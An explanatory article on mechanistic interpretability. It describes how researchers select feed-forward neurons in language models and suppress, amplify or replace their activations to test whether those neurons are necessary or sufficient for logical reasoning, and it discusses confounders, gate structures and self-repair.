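# Changing the activations of selected neurons and measuring the effect on logical reasoning in language models

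## Neurons, activation values and logical reasoning

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. As it runs, it computes many intermediate numbers, which researchers can change mid-computation. In some studies, they zero, amplify or overwrite the values of a small set of neurons, then count how many reasoning problems the model still solves. If accuracy drops sharply, the model was probably relying on those neurons. If accuracy barely changes, either the neurons had little to do with the task or other parts of the network could compensate for them. Researchers use these experiments to find out whether a model's logical reasoning depends on a few identifiable parts or on most of the network.

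Researchers use "neuron" for several different parts of a model, and much of their published work on "reasoning" concerns mathematics problems, which test other skills as well as logic.

### From text to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next (*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, 2024). To generate text, the software picks one token based on these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

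Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The layers of the model then add to this vector, one after another. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: at each token position it is the sum of the original vector and everything the layers have added so far. For one layer,

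h_new = h_old + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a score for each vocabulary token, then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function.

The attention output comes from several attention heads, which copy information from earlier token positions to the current one, while the feed-forward block works only on the current position. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) also describes this difference. If a logic problem gives a rule in one sentence and a fact in the next, attention heads must bring the two together at one position before feed-forward neurons can work on the combination.

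### The activation value of a neuron

Neurons are part of the feed-forward block. In the older design, each neuron multiplies the incoming vector by its input weights, sums the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation value at that token position. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (Knittel and Pfister, 2026) describes each neuron as also having an output vector, with the activation value setting how much of that vector enters the residual stream.

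Most recent models use a gated version of this block. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) proposed several gated forms, and one of them, SwiGLU, is still the most widely adopted according to *Prox* (2026), which lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models that use it. The formula is

FFN(x) = W_down(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

Here x is the residual stream at one position after a rescaling step, and the three W's are matrices of learned weights. The function σ is nonlinear; in SwiGLU it multiplies a number z by a factor between 0 and 1 that grows with z. The sign ⊙ stands for multiplication entry by entry. Everything inside the outer bracket is therefore a vector with one entry per neuron, and the i-th entry is the activation value of neuron i:

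a_i = σ(w_gate,i · x) × (w_up,i · x)

Multiplying a matrix by a vector gives a weighted sum of the matrix's columns. Write v_i for the i-th column of W_down, which is the neuron's output vector, and the whole block becomes

FFN(x) = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_n v_n

Neuron i adds a_i times v_i to the residual stream. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022) also writes the feed-forward layer's output as a sum of these terms. This decomposition makes it possible to intervene on single neurons, because changing a_i alters only one term of the sum.

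Suppose the gate weights of a neuron give 2 on some input, so that σ returns about 1.76. If the up weights give 0.454, the activation value is 1.76 × 0.454, or about 0.8. If they give −0.454 instead, the value is about −0.8, and the neuron subtracts its output vector from the stream. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that strong activations of gated neurons can have either sign. Zero is therefore not the minimum, and setting the value to zero lowers it if it was 0.8 but raises it if it was −0.8.

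The word "active" is ambiguous for the same reason. *Soft Reasoning* (2025) counts a neuron as active when the gate factor alone, σ(w_gate,i · x), exceeds zero. By this definition, the neurons at 0.8 and −0.8 are both active, although they push the residual stream in opposite directions.

### One formula for the interventions

Nearly everything that researchers do to a neuron's activation value fits one line:

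a' = λa + β

An intervention changes an activation from a to a' = λa + β, where the researcher chooses the multiplier λ and the constant β. In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) showed that a family of published steering methods can be written as linear maps of this form. Some of those methods set an activation to an average, some dampen it, and most add an offset. Replacing an activation also fits this form if β can vary between inputs.

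For example, a neuron might have an activation of a = 0.8, an average activation of 0.3 over ordinary text, and an activation of −0.2 on some other input. The researcher might choose an offset of 0.5.

| Intervention | λ | β | New value a' | Change in the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 v |
| Suppress to the average | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.5 v |
| Dampen by half | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 v |
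| Amplify by a factor of two | 2 | 0 | 1.6 | +0.8 v |
| Amplify by an offset | 1 | 0.5 | 1.3 | +0.5 v |
| Replace with the value from another input | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1.0 v |

When λ is 0, the neuron's original value is discarded, along with any information it carried about the input. Suppression to the average and replacement look alike in the formula, but the average is the same for every input, whereas a replacement value carries information about one other input. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, take replacement values from a nearly identical problem, such as 86 + 16 for 86 + 15.

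An offset with λ = 1 shifts the neuron's activation by a constant, so the activation still varies with the input as before. The two kinds of amplification can have opposite effects. For a neuron at −0.8, a factor of two gives −1.6, which strengthens the neuron's contribution, while the offset of 0.5 gives −0.3, which weakens it.

In retention, the researcher leaves the selected neurons unchanged (λ = 1, β = 0) and uses the same formula to suppress all the others at the same place.

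The effects of all these changes spread, because later layers take the altered residual stream as input and attention heads carry the alteration to later token positions. Large changes carry another risk. Rodríguez and colleagues warn that a constant shift can push activations outside the range that occurred in training, which can harm the model's general performance. A loss of accuracy on logic problems might then come mostly from this general harm rather than from a specific effect on logical reasoning.

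### What researchers count as a neuron

A neuron is usually defined as one of the intermediate dimensions of the feed-forward block, as the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) puts it. The formula above and the work of Han and colleagues follow this definition. Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026) also use it in *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, where their method, AdaRAS, adds an offset to selected activation values just before W_down.

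In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) study entries of the residual stream rather than neurons. Their "units" are the coordinates of the vector that leaves each transformer block. Llama-3-8B has 32 blocks and a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, so it has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units, and the top 1% is about 1,311 units. Han and colleagues nevertheless call these units "neurons" when they summarise the work.

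A feed-forward neuron has its own output vector, so suppressing it removes one term from one block's output. A coordinate of the residual stream has no such vector and holds a share of what every earlier layer has added, so suppressing it removes part of all those contributions. The coordinates are also arbitrary in that, as Elhage and colleagues note, rotating the residual stream together with the matrices that interact with it would not change the model's behaviour. Feed-forward neurons can't be freely rotated in this way because the block's nonlinear function acts on each one separately. A feed-forward layer also typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. One per cent of "the neurons" is therefore a different number and kind of unit from one paper to the next.

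*How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) uses a third definition, in which a neuron is any single row or column of a parameter matrix in the attention or feed-forward part, and deactivating it means setting those parameters to zero. Inside a SwiGLU block, this agrees with the usual definition, because zeroing either a neuron's gate weights, its up weights or its output vector is enough to remove its contribution. The rows and columns of attention matrices have no equivalent under the usual definition.

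Individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, as *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* stresses, so a neuron that helps with conditionals may also help with something unrelated to logic. This is one reason researchers usually select and change groups of neurons rather than single ones.

### What counts as logical reasoning

Logical reasoning is judging or deriving what follows from given premises. An argument is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, and this depends on the argument's structure, whatever its subject. The standard test material is the conditional, a rule of the form "if A, then B". The part after "if" is the antecedent and the part after "then" is the consequent. A second premise affirms or denies one of the two, which gives four forms. Take the rule "If the lamp is on, the room is bright":

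| Form | Second premise | Conclusion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | The lamp is on. | The room is bright. | valid |
| Modus tollens | The room is not bright. | The lamp is not on. | valid |
| Denying the antecedent | The lamp is not on. | The room is not bright. | invalid |
| Affirming the consequent | The room is bright. | The lamp is on. | invalid |

The last two are invalid because the sun may be shining. A model that only matched words between the premises and the conclusion would accept all four, so a test must include the invalid forms.

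In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) built a set of 10,720 such items in varied wording, half of them valid. One item has the premises that the desk is pink and that if the desk is cool then it is pink, and the conclusion that the desk is cool. The right answer is "invalid", since the argument affirms the consequent. They also test the model on invented words, because with real words it might be judging arguments by how plausible the conclusion sounds.

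Other tests require several steps of inference. From "all blints are snicks", "all snicks are cumps" and "Hannah is a blint", it follows in two steps that Hannah is a cump. This demands more than a single conditional because the model has to find the relevant premises and retain the intermediate result, but the text still contains all the information it needs.

Arithmetic, unlike logical reasoning, involves no premises. To multiply 37 by 24, a model needs number facts and a procedure. A mathematics word problem requires it to understand the story, choose the operations, calculate, and draw some inferences. A model can reason correctly and still get the answer wrong because of an addition error. When suppressing some neurons lowers a model's score on a mathematics benchmark, the score alone does not show which of these abilities got worse. Similarly, a higher score alone does not show which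 ability improved. Dong and colleagues evaluate AdaRAS on ten benchmarks, all in mathematics or coding.

Commonsense questions also differ from logic problems in that a model can answer them from knowledge that no premise states. For example, whether a calm lake reflects more sunlight than a ploughed field depends on what lakes and fields are like.

Researchers do not agree on the boundaries of logical reasoning. Han and colleagues group arithmetic, logic and code as "formal reasoning", separate from language, social reasoning and physical reasoning. Kean and Boix-Adsera use multiplication as a control task that an intervention on logic should leave intact. Both choices are defensible, but an average over arithmetic, logic and code cannot show that a subset of neurons serves logic in particular.

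### Necessary and sufficient neuron subsets

A neuron subset is necessary for a task if the model cannot do the task without it. To test this, researchers suppress the subset, leave the rest of the model running, and check whether accuracy falls to or near chance, which is 50% for valid-or-invalid questions with equal numbers of each. A fall from 95% to 85% would show that the neurons contribute something, but that the model still performs fairly well without them.

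A subset of neurons is sufficient if the model can do the task without the other neurons at the same location in the model. In the direct test, called retention, researchers suppress all those other neurons and check whether the model remains accurate. In the alternative, called replacement, they give the model an altered problem that leads it to a different answer, set only the selected neurons to their values from the original problem, and check whether the original answer returns.

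Neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other. Neurons that detect the word "not" might be necessary for modus tollens but insufficient on their own. If two groups of neurons performed the same function, each group could be sufficient without being necessary.

A published example of the first situation comes from arithmetic. *An Investigation of Neuron Activation as a Unified Lens* (2024) reports on "reasoning neurons" in Llama2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. Based on an experiment that disturbed these neurons with random noise, the paper describes their activation as necessary but not sufficient for arithmetic reasoning. Their activity may indicate only that certain concepts have appeared in the model's text, and a prompt can make a model write a string of such concepts without working anything out.

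## How the neurons are selected

Llama-2-7B has 352,256 feed-forward neurons, with 11,008 in each of its 32 layers. To find the few that might matter for reasoning, researchers compute a score for every neuron and keep those with the highest scores. Some scores compare a neuron's activation values on two sets of texts, such as correct and incorrect solutions. Others estimate how much the model's answer would change if the neuron's activation value changed. Selecting neurons by different scores can give quite different sets, even on the same data.

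### Comparing correct with incorrect reasoning

The simplest score is a difference between two means. Dong and colleagues have a model solve each mathematics problem several times and write out its steps, so that some of these reasoning traces end in the right answer and some in a wrong one. For every neuron, they average the activation value over all the tokens of a trace. They then pair each correct trace with an incorrect one for the same problem, subtract, and average over the pairs:

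difference = m_correct − m_incorrect

In one Qwen3 model, for example, neuron 3028 in layer 27 was much more active in correct traces, while neurons 246 and 1908 in layer 26 were more active in incorrect ones.

The difference favours neurons with large activation values. A neuron that usually sits around 3 can show a bigger difference by chance than a neuron around 0.02 can show at all. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Neuron Activation Differential Analysis*, therefore divide instead of subtracting:

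ratio = m_correct / m_incorrect

Their reason is that average activation varies so much from layer to layer that no single cut-off on the difference would suit every layer. Dong and colleagues keep the difference but add a filter. They retain a neuron only if its two means have opposite signs:

m_correct × m_incorrect < 0

Three invented neurons show how far these rules can diverge.

| Neuron | Correct mean | Incorrect mean | Ratio | Difference | Opposite signs? |
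|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.01 | no |
| B | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | no |
| C | 0.2 | −0.1 | −2.0 | 0.3 | yes |

Neuron A has the highest ratio, B has the largest difference, and only C passes the sign filter.

A's ratio is high because its denominator, the incorrect mean, is close to zero. If that mean were 0.001 instead of 0.01, a change too small to affect the model much, the ratio would rise from 2 to 20. Negative mean activations also distort the ranking, and C comes last by ratio although its difference is thirty times that of A. If both means are negative, the ratio reverses the order. For example, a neuron with a mean of −0.2 on correct traces and −0.1 on incorrect ones has a ratio of 2, although its activation is lower when the reasoning is correct.

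Tang and colleagues' algorithm averages the magnitudes (L2 norms) of the activation values, which prevents negative ratios but discards the sign. A neuron that stays at 0.2 throughout correct solutions and at −0.2 throughout incorrect ones has a ratio of 1, so the algorithm would not select it. They also keep only neurons with high ratios, which excludes those that respond more strongly to faulty reasoning.

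The sign filter would catch that neuron. The argument for the filter is that a neuron whose value changes sign, like C, pushes the residual stream in opposite directions in correct and incorrect reasoning. But crossing zero has no special effect on the later layers. A fall from 0.5 to 0.2 changes the residual stream by exactly as much as a fall from 0.2 to −0.1, yet only the second passes the filter. Sampling error can also flip the sign of a mean close to zero, so Dong and colleagues rank the remaining neurons by the size of the difference. They report higher accuracy with the filter on three sets of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, but the gains are only one question out of 23, two out of 22 and three out of 150.

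Rules that select neurons by their activation values alone don't account for the length of each neuron's output vector. A neuron with small activation values and a long output vector can contribute more to the residual stream than one with larger activation values and a shorter output vector.

### Statistical tests and trained probes

A difference is more convincing if it is consistent across items. AlKhamissi and colleagues use Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two means by its standard error:

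t = (m_1 − m_2) / √(s_1²/n_1 + s_2²/n_2)

Here s_1 and s_2 are the standard deviations on the two sides, and n_1 and n_2 are the numbers of items. Suppose each side has 100 traces, and the standard deviation between traces is 2 for B and 0.3 for C. Then t is about 1.8 for B and 7.1 for C, so C now ranks well above B. But a tiny difference also gets a high t if it is very regular, as differences in format tend to be. AlKhamissi and colleagues apply the test to coordinates of the residual stream, but the formula works equally well for feed-forward neurons.

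The scores so far treat each neuron separately. A probe combines them: it is a small classifier that researchers train to predict, from many activation values at once, whether a trace is correct. A linear probe computes

w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + … + w_n a_n + b

and the size of the weight w_i then serves as the score of neuron i. Dong and colleagues trained such a probe on activation values at the last token of each trace, and used it as a rival to their own rule. On AIME problems and Qwen3-1.7B it reached an AUROC of 0.76, which means that it ranked a random correct trace above a random incorrect one 76% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. On AMC-12, another competition, and the larger Qwen3-4B the figure was 67%.

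The probe had 131,072 neurons as input but only 120 traces from AIME, or 104 from AMC-12. With over a thousand weights per trace, many combinations of weights fit the data equally well. Dong and colleagues used a penalty that drives most weights to zero. If two neurons carry the same information, it may keep one and drop the other more or less arbitrarily, so a low weight is poor evidence that a neuron is irrelevant. A high weight also does not show that the model uses the neuron, because the probe only needs the information to be present in the neuron's activations.

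### Estimating the effect on the answer

A neuron can differ reliably between correct and incorrect reasoning without influencing the answer. Attribution patching, the method that Han and colleagues use, tries to exclude such neurons by multiplying the difference by a measure of influence:

attribution_i = (a_i on the original problem − a_i on the altered problem) × gradient_i

The altered problem has a different right answer. The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the original answer over the altered one changes as the neuron's activation a_i changes. Suppose a neuron has the value 0.8 on the original problem and −0.2 on the altered one, and a gradient of 0.05. Its attribution is the difference between the two values times the gradient, or 1.0 × 0.05 = 0.05. The attribution predicts how much the preference would change if a researcher replaced one value with the other.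 A neuron with a difference of 3 and a gradient of 0 has an attribution of 0.

Estimating the effects with gradients takes less computation than replacing neurons one at a time, because a single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the neurons, whereas replacement requires a separate run of the model for each. However, the estimate extends the slope at one point over the whole distance between two activation values, so it can be wrong if the true effect levels off or reverses in between. The score is zero for any neuron that has the same value on both problems, however much the model depends on it. Han and colleagues compute the score only at the last token of the prompt, so it also misses neurons whose contribution comes earlier, while the model is processing the premises.

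Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, handle the straight-line problem with integrated gradients. They raise part of a neuron's activation (the factor from the up weights) from zero to its actual value in small steps, and add up the gradients of the correct answer's probability along the way. Their method, QRNCA, then reduces the score of neurons that turn up for many questions:

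final score = attribution × log(number of questions / (number of questions where the neuron scores highly + 1))

They used 552 school-subject questions. With natural logarithms, a neuron's attribution is multiplied by 5.6 if the neuron scores highly on one question and by 0.7 if it scores highly on 275. Finally, they deleted the neurons that still recurred often, many of which promote option letters such as "A" and "B" or words such as "the". This left about 13 neurons per question.

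Chen and colleagues compared selection rules by suppressing each set of neurons and dividing the effect on the question the set was selected for by the effect on unrelated questions. In Llama-2-7B, the ratio was 5.6 for the full method, 1.1 without the discount for recurring neurons, and 1.0 for the most active neurons. The discount makes sense for these knowledge questions because each fact may have its own neurons. It could backfire for logic, because it would remove a neuron that helped with every conditional argument and so recurred across all the questions. Their observation about option letters also applies to logic, because a neuron that merely promotes the word "valid" would have a high attribution in a valid-or-invalid test.

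How well do gradients predict what an intervention does? Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, measured this on prompts about facts. They moved single activation values up and down in small steps, recorded the probability of the correct answer, and fitted a line. The slope is the neuron's measured effect. Across six models, the plain gradient had an average correlation of −0.43 with this slope, but the sizes of the two, ignoring sign, correlated at 0.96. They therefore propose a corrected score, NeurGrad:

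NeurGrad = gradient × sign of the activation value

For Llama-2-7B, the correlation with the measured slope rose from 0.30 to 0.81, compared with 0.54 for integrated gradients. The calculation took an average of 0.16 seconds per prompt instead of 19. It isn't obvious why the correction is needed. Zhao and colleagues explain the straight lines by the model's local differentiability, but if that is the reason, the plain gradient should already be the right slope. Still, their measurements give reason not to trust the sign of an attribution score that nobody has checked against real interventions.

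### What else differs between the two sides

All the comparative scores depend on the two sets of texts that researchers compare, called contrast data. Any systematic difference between the sets can raise a neuron's rank.

Problem difficulty is the most obvious confounder when comparing correct and incorrect reasoning. Easy problems yield mostly correct traces and hard problems mostly incorrect ones, so the comparison can select neurons that respond to hard problems. Activations do contain information about difficulty. A separate classifier by Dong and colleagues used them to predict from the problem alone, before any reasoning, whether the model would fail, with an AUROC of 0.83 on AIME. Comparing traces for the same problem removes this confounder but excludes problems that the model always or never solves. For their probe, Dong and colleagues had the larger Qwen3-32B solve each problem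 eight times and kept only problems with exactly four correct and four incorrect traces, which left 15 of 60 AIME problems and 13 of 104 from AMC-12. Tang and colleagues average over all correct solutions and all incorrect ones without pairing them by problem, so some difference in difficulty remains unless every problem contributes equally to both averages.

Correct and incorrect traces for the same problem can still differ in ways other than correctness. An incorrect trace may be longer, repeat itself, or express more doubt. Averaging over tokens stops a long trace from counting more, but the average still includes more late positions, where the model may be backtracking. The correct traces for a problem also share the same final answer, while the incorrect ones can end in many different answers. And a correct answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. Tang and colleagues manually removed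 solutions with faulty steps, whereas Dong and colleagues sorted traces by the final answer alone.

AlKhamissi and colleagues select units by contrasting hard items with easy ones, a design from brain imaging. Their 100 hard items ask for the sum or difference of two numbers between 100 and 200, and their 100 easy items use numbers from 1 to 20. The top-ranking units may respond to effort or, equally, to three-digit numbers, and neither has much to do with logical inference.

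Valid and invalid arguments seem a better contrast for logic, provided that the argument forms are balanced. If the valid side contained only modus ponens and the invalid side only denying the antecedent, every invalid item would contain two negations ("The lamp is not on", "The room is not bright") and no valid item would contain any. Neurons that detect the word "not" might then get the highest scores. Adding modus tollens to the valid side and affirming the consequent to the invalid side balances the negations. However, the model is still about to write "valid" on one side and "invalid" on the other, so neurons that merely help to produce those words will also differ in activation.

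Han and colleagues match their pairs most closely. The two versions of a problem have the same number of tokens and the same format, and they keep only pairs where the model answers both versions correctly. But in three of their four logic tasks, only the question changes. The premises of one item are that farmers are smart if they are proud, that they are bold if they are smart, and that they are proud. The question is which of two conclusions is right in the original version, and which is wrong in the altered one. The inference from the premises is the same in both, so neurons that perform it could have the same activation each time and score zero, while neurons that track the word "wrong" would score highly. Only the task with syllogisms in ordinary English changes the proposed conclusion, for example from "some writers are not chefs" to "all writers are not chefs", which makes a valid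 argument invalid.

### How many neurons to keep

Researchers rank the neurons by score and choose a cutoff, which selects anywhere from a handful of neurons to a sizeable share of the network.

| Work | Score | Task behind the selection | Size of the subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | difference with sign filter | competition mathematics and coding | 50 neurons, about 0.03% |
| Tang and colleagues | ratio | competition mathematics | top 10%, then only ratios above 1.15 |
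| Han and colleagues | attribution patching | 46 tasks, four of them logic | top 0.1%, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | t-test | hard against easy arithmetic | top 1% of residual-stream coordinates |
| Chen and colleagues | integrated gradients with discount | school-subject knowledge | about 13 neurons per question |

Selecting a fixed percentage of neurons always returns a subset, even if none are relevant. If none of a model's residual-stream coordinates had anything to do with arithmetic, and there were 100 items per side, the top 1% would still have t values above roughly 2.3 by chance alone. A threshold such as 1.15 can select no neurons at all. Tang and colleagues checked their threshold by comparing solutions of different quality, which gave a pronounced peak in the ratios around 1.16, and solutions of the same quality, which showed no marked differences.

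Some researchers choose how many neurons to change by trying several numbers. Dong and colleagues found that accuracy on AIME peaked when they changed about 50 neurons and was around six points lower with 2,000. This is reasonable as engineering, but AIME is also one of the benchmarks on which they report gains, so some of those gains probably come from the tuning.

Ranking neurons by predicted effect has a further problem, because influential neurons are common. In the three Llama-2 models that Zhao and colleagues tested, between 92% and 97% of randomly sampled neurons had a nearly linear effect on the answer's probability. Positive and negative effects were about equally frequent, and the total influence was spread over most of the network. Even randomly chosen neurons changed the output fairly predictably when the researchers shifted each in its favourable direction, and the small effects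 added up. So if a researcher changes the thousand neurons with the largest predicted effect on an answer and the answer changes, this mostly confirms that the prediction works. Han and colleagues recognise this and test each set of neurons only on tasks other than the one used to select it.

### Whether different choices select the same neurons

Strong activation is a poor guide to which neurons separate good from bad solutions in mathematics, at least in the middle layers. Tang and colleagues compared the neurons they had selected in Llama-3.2-3B with the most active 5% to 50% of neurons in each layer. The overlap was low in the middle layers and higher in the early and late ones.

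Two rules can also select neurons in different layers. For Dong and colleagues, selecting by probe weights led to widespread changes in early layers, while selecting by the difference with the sign filter concentrated the changes in later layers. The first rule used the last token and the second used the whole trace, so the formulas alone don't explain why the layers differed.

The data also affects which neurons are selected. Tang and colleagues repeated their selection for each of seven branches of mathematics and found neurons that were selected for only one branch: 4,246 for geometry, 1,580 for algebra and 278 for number theory. They interpret these as specialised neurons, and some probably are. But two samples of geometry problems would also yield partly different neurons, so the counts alone don't show how many are specialised and how many result from sampling noise. Small samples increase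 this noise. AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units involved in reasoning about beliefs, using ten stories in each of the two sets they compared, and found the units scattered across the layers. They suspect that the small number of stories caused this.

Han and colleagues provide the most systematic comparison, but between tasks rather than rules. For each pair of tasks, they divided the number of neurons selected for both tasks by the number selected for at least one. They did this in six models, for pairs within each of four domains (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning) and for pairs across domains.

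| Neurons kept per task | Overlap within a domain | Overlap across domains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% |

At the 0.1% cut-off, two tasks in the same domain share roughly 23% of their selected neurons, and two tasks in different domains share about 6%. Two random sets would share only about 0.1%, so the selection is not arbitrary. The pattern of overlaps was similar in all six models, but the difference between same-domain and cross-domain overlap shrinks as more neurons are selected. For formal reasoning alone, the average overlap was 14.2%, but only four of the 20 tasks included in that average are logic tasks.

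Shared vocabulary might explain part of the overlap, since social tasks mention people and physical tasks mention objects. Han and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, an early model that handles such words but can't solve the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else, but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

A direct test of stability could split the contrast data for one task at random, apply the same selection rule to each half, and compare the overlap between the two sets of neurons with the overlap expected by chance. A weaker test is whether neurons selected on one dataset are useful on another. Dong and colleagues found that neurons selected on AIME worked about as well on seven other mathematics and coding benchmarks as neurons selected on each benchmark itself. This may be because the selections largely coincide, or because many different sets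 of 50 neurons would work.

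## What an intervention can show about necessity and sufficiency

A high selection score makes a neuron a candidate, but only an intervention can show whether the model's answers depend on it. Suppression tests whether a subset of neurons is necessary, while retention and replacement test whether it is sufficient. Amplification tests only whether the subset can change the answer.

Replacement can also test necessity if it is done in the other direction, by overwriting activations on the original problem with those from the altered one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions are not symmetric.

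Neither test of sufficiency shows that a subset of neurons performs the whole computation, because the neurons' activations already depend on what earlier layers computed. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". If a researcher runs the model on random words and restores only that neuron's value, the model predicts "Prize" again, although the neuron could not have detected the phrase without the head. In the same way, restoring a late neuron that only raises the score of "valid" could bring back the correct answer to a logic problem.

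### Two neurons and a threshold

Suppose a model uses two neurons to judge arguments, one for each premise. Each neuron has the value 1 when its premise supports the conclusion and 0 when it doesn't, and the model answers "valid" when the sum of the two values exceeds a threshold. In the test set, both values are 1 for every valid argument and 0 for every invalid one.

| Intervention on a valid item | Sum | Answer at threshold 0.5 | Answer at threshold 1.5 |
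|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | valid | valid |
| Suppress one neuron, retain the other | 1 | valid | invalid |
| Suppress both | 0 | invalid | invalid |

At a threshold of 0.5, either neuron is sufficient on its own, so neither is necessary. Raising the threshold to 1.5 makes both neurons necessary, and neither is then sufficient alone. Suppression leaves the invalid items at 0, so the model still gets those right, and it performs at chance if it answers "invalid" to everything.

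Suppressing one of the two neurons here is the same as retaining only the other. Likewise, if the model stays accurate when a larger subset is suppressed, the remaining neurons at that location are sufficient.

The lower threshold makes the pair an OR gate, and the higher one makes it an AND gate. Heimersheim and Nanda use such gates to show what each kind of test misses. Suppressing neurons one at a time would miss both members of the OR gate, and restoring them one at a time, on an item where both are 0, would miss both members of the AND gate. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to larger circuits and added a third type, the adder, where each component contributes its own share and can be detected by both tests. In the language models they examined, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function,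 while AND gates often joined paths for different functions that were all needed.

The analysis also shows a weakness of gradient-based selection. When the sum is 2 and the threshold is 0.5, a small change to either neuron does not change the answer. The gradient is therefore zero for both neurons, and so is any score that multiplies by it, which makes both neurons appear irrelevant.

*A Implies B* (2024) tests necessity and sufficiency separately on propositional logic, though for attention heads rather than neurons. Each problem gave two rules and three facts and asked for the truth value of one variable. To test sufficiency in Gemma-2-9B, the experimenters let 13 heads work normally and fixed all the others at their values from a problem with a different question. The model's preference for the right answer kept 94% of its normal size. To test necessity, they also fixed any one of four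 groups among the 13, and the preference fell to 17% or reversed. This shows that each group is necessary only while the other heads are fixed, since fixed heads can't compensate for a loss.

### Leverage without sufficiency

Amplification tests whether a larger value changes the answer. If the two neurons have the values 1 and 0.4 on a valid item, perhaps because one premise is worded unusually, their sum of 1.4 is below the threshold of 1.5 and the model wrongly answers "invalid". Multiplying the first value by 1.2 raises the sum to 1.6 and corrects the answer.

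The amplified neuron was already working normally, and the weak signal came from the other one. Its normal value of 1 is below the threshold, so the amplified neuron is not sufficient on its own. The experiment shows that a researcher can push the answer across the threshold by changing this neuron's value.

The same intervention can also cause errors. On an invalid item with the values 1 and 0, the model correctly answers "invalid". Doubling the first value gives 2 and 0, and the model wrongly answers "valid". Any factor above 1.1 corrects the valid item, but any factor above 1.5 also makes the model answer the invalid one wrongly. A factor of 1.2 would therefore raise accuracy on these two items, while a factor of 2 would correct one answer and make the other wrong. Neither factor makes the model better at detecting whether a premise supports the conclusion.

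If changing a neuron has no effect on the answer, that is also only weak evidence that the neuron is irrelevant. When both neurons have a value of 1 and the threshold for "valid" is 0.5, amplifying either one changes nothing because the answer is already "valid".

### A neuron that scales every signal

Now add a neuron whose value g multiplies every signal in the model, so that the model answers "valid" when

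g × (a_1 + a_2) > 1.5

Suppose a neuron's activation, g, is normally 1 and multiplies the signals a model uses for logic, arithmetic, grammar and factual recall. If a researcher sets g to zero, the logic signal becomes zero on every problem and accuracy falls to chance, so the neuron is necessary for logic. But arithmetic, grammar and factual recall collapse as well. Suppressing the neuron only on logic problems can't distinguish it from one that detects a premise, so researchers need to test other tasks too.

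A milder version of the same problem can occur when two tasks share an answer format. Kean and Boix-Adsera found that the directions needed for their logic task in a late layer of Qwen3-8B encoded the choice between the answers "1" and "2". A factual quiz used the same two answers.

### Redundancy and self-repair

In the two-neuron example, suppressing one neuron leaves the other unchanged. In a real model, the outputs of later layers can change in ways that offset the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair.

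Kevin Wang and colleagues found an early case of backup heads compensating for suppressed ones in GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads help copy the right name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that suppressing all three lowers the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits (scores before the softmax). Eight backup heads compensate for most of the loss by raising their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Suppressing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

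McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model recalling facts. When they suppressed one attention layer, a later attention layer could contribute more. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading word, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The compensation appeared even though the model was trained without dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), which Wang and colleagues had suspected was the cause of backups.

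Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text:

self-repair = change in the right word's score − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head directly contributes 0.5 and suppressing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A researcher who judged the head by the 0.2 drop would miss more than half of its direct contribution. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original contribution, so suppressing a helpful head improved the prediction.

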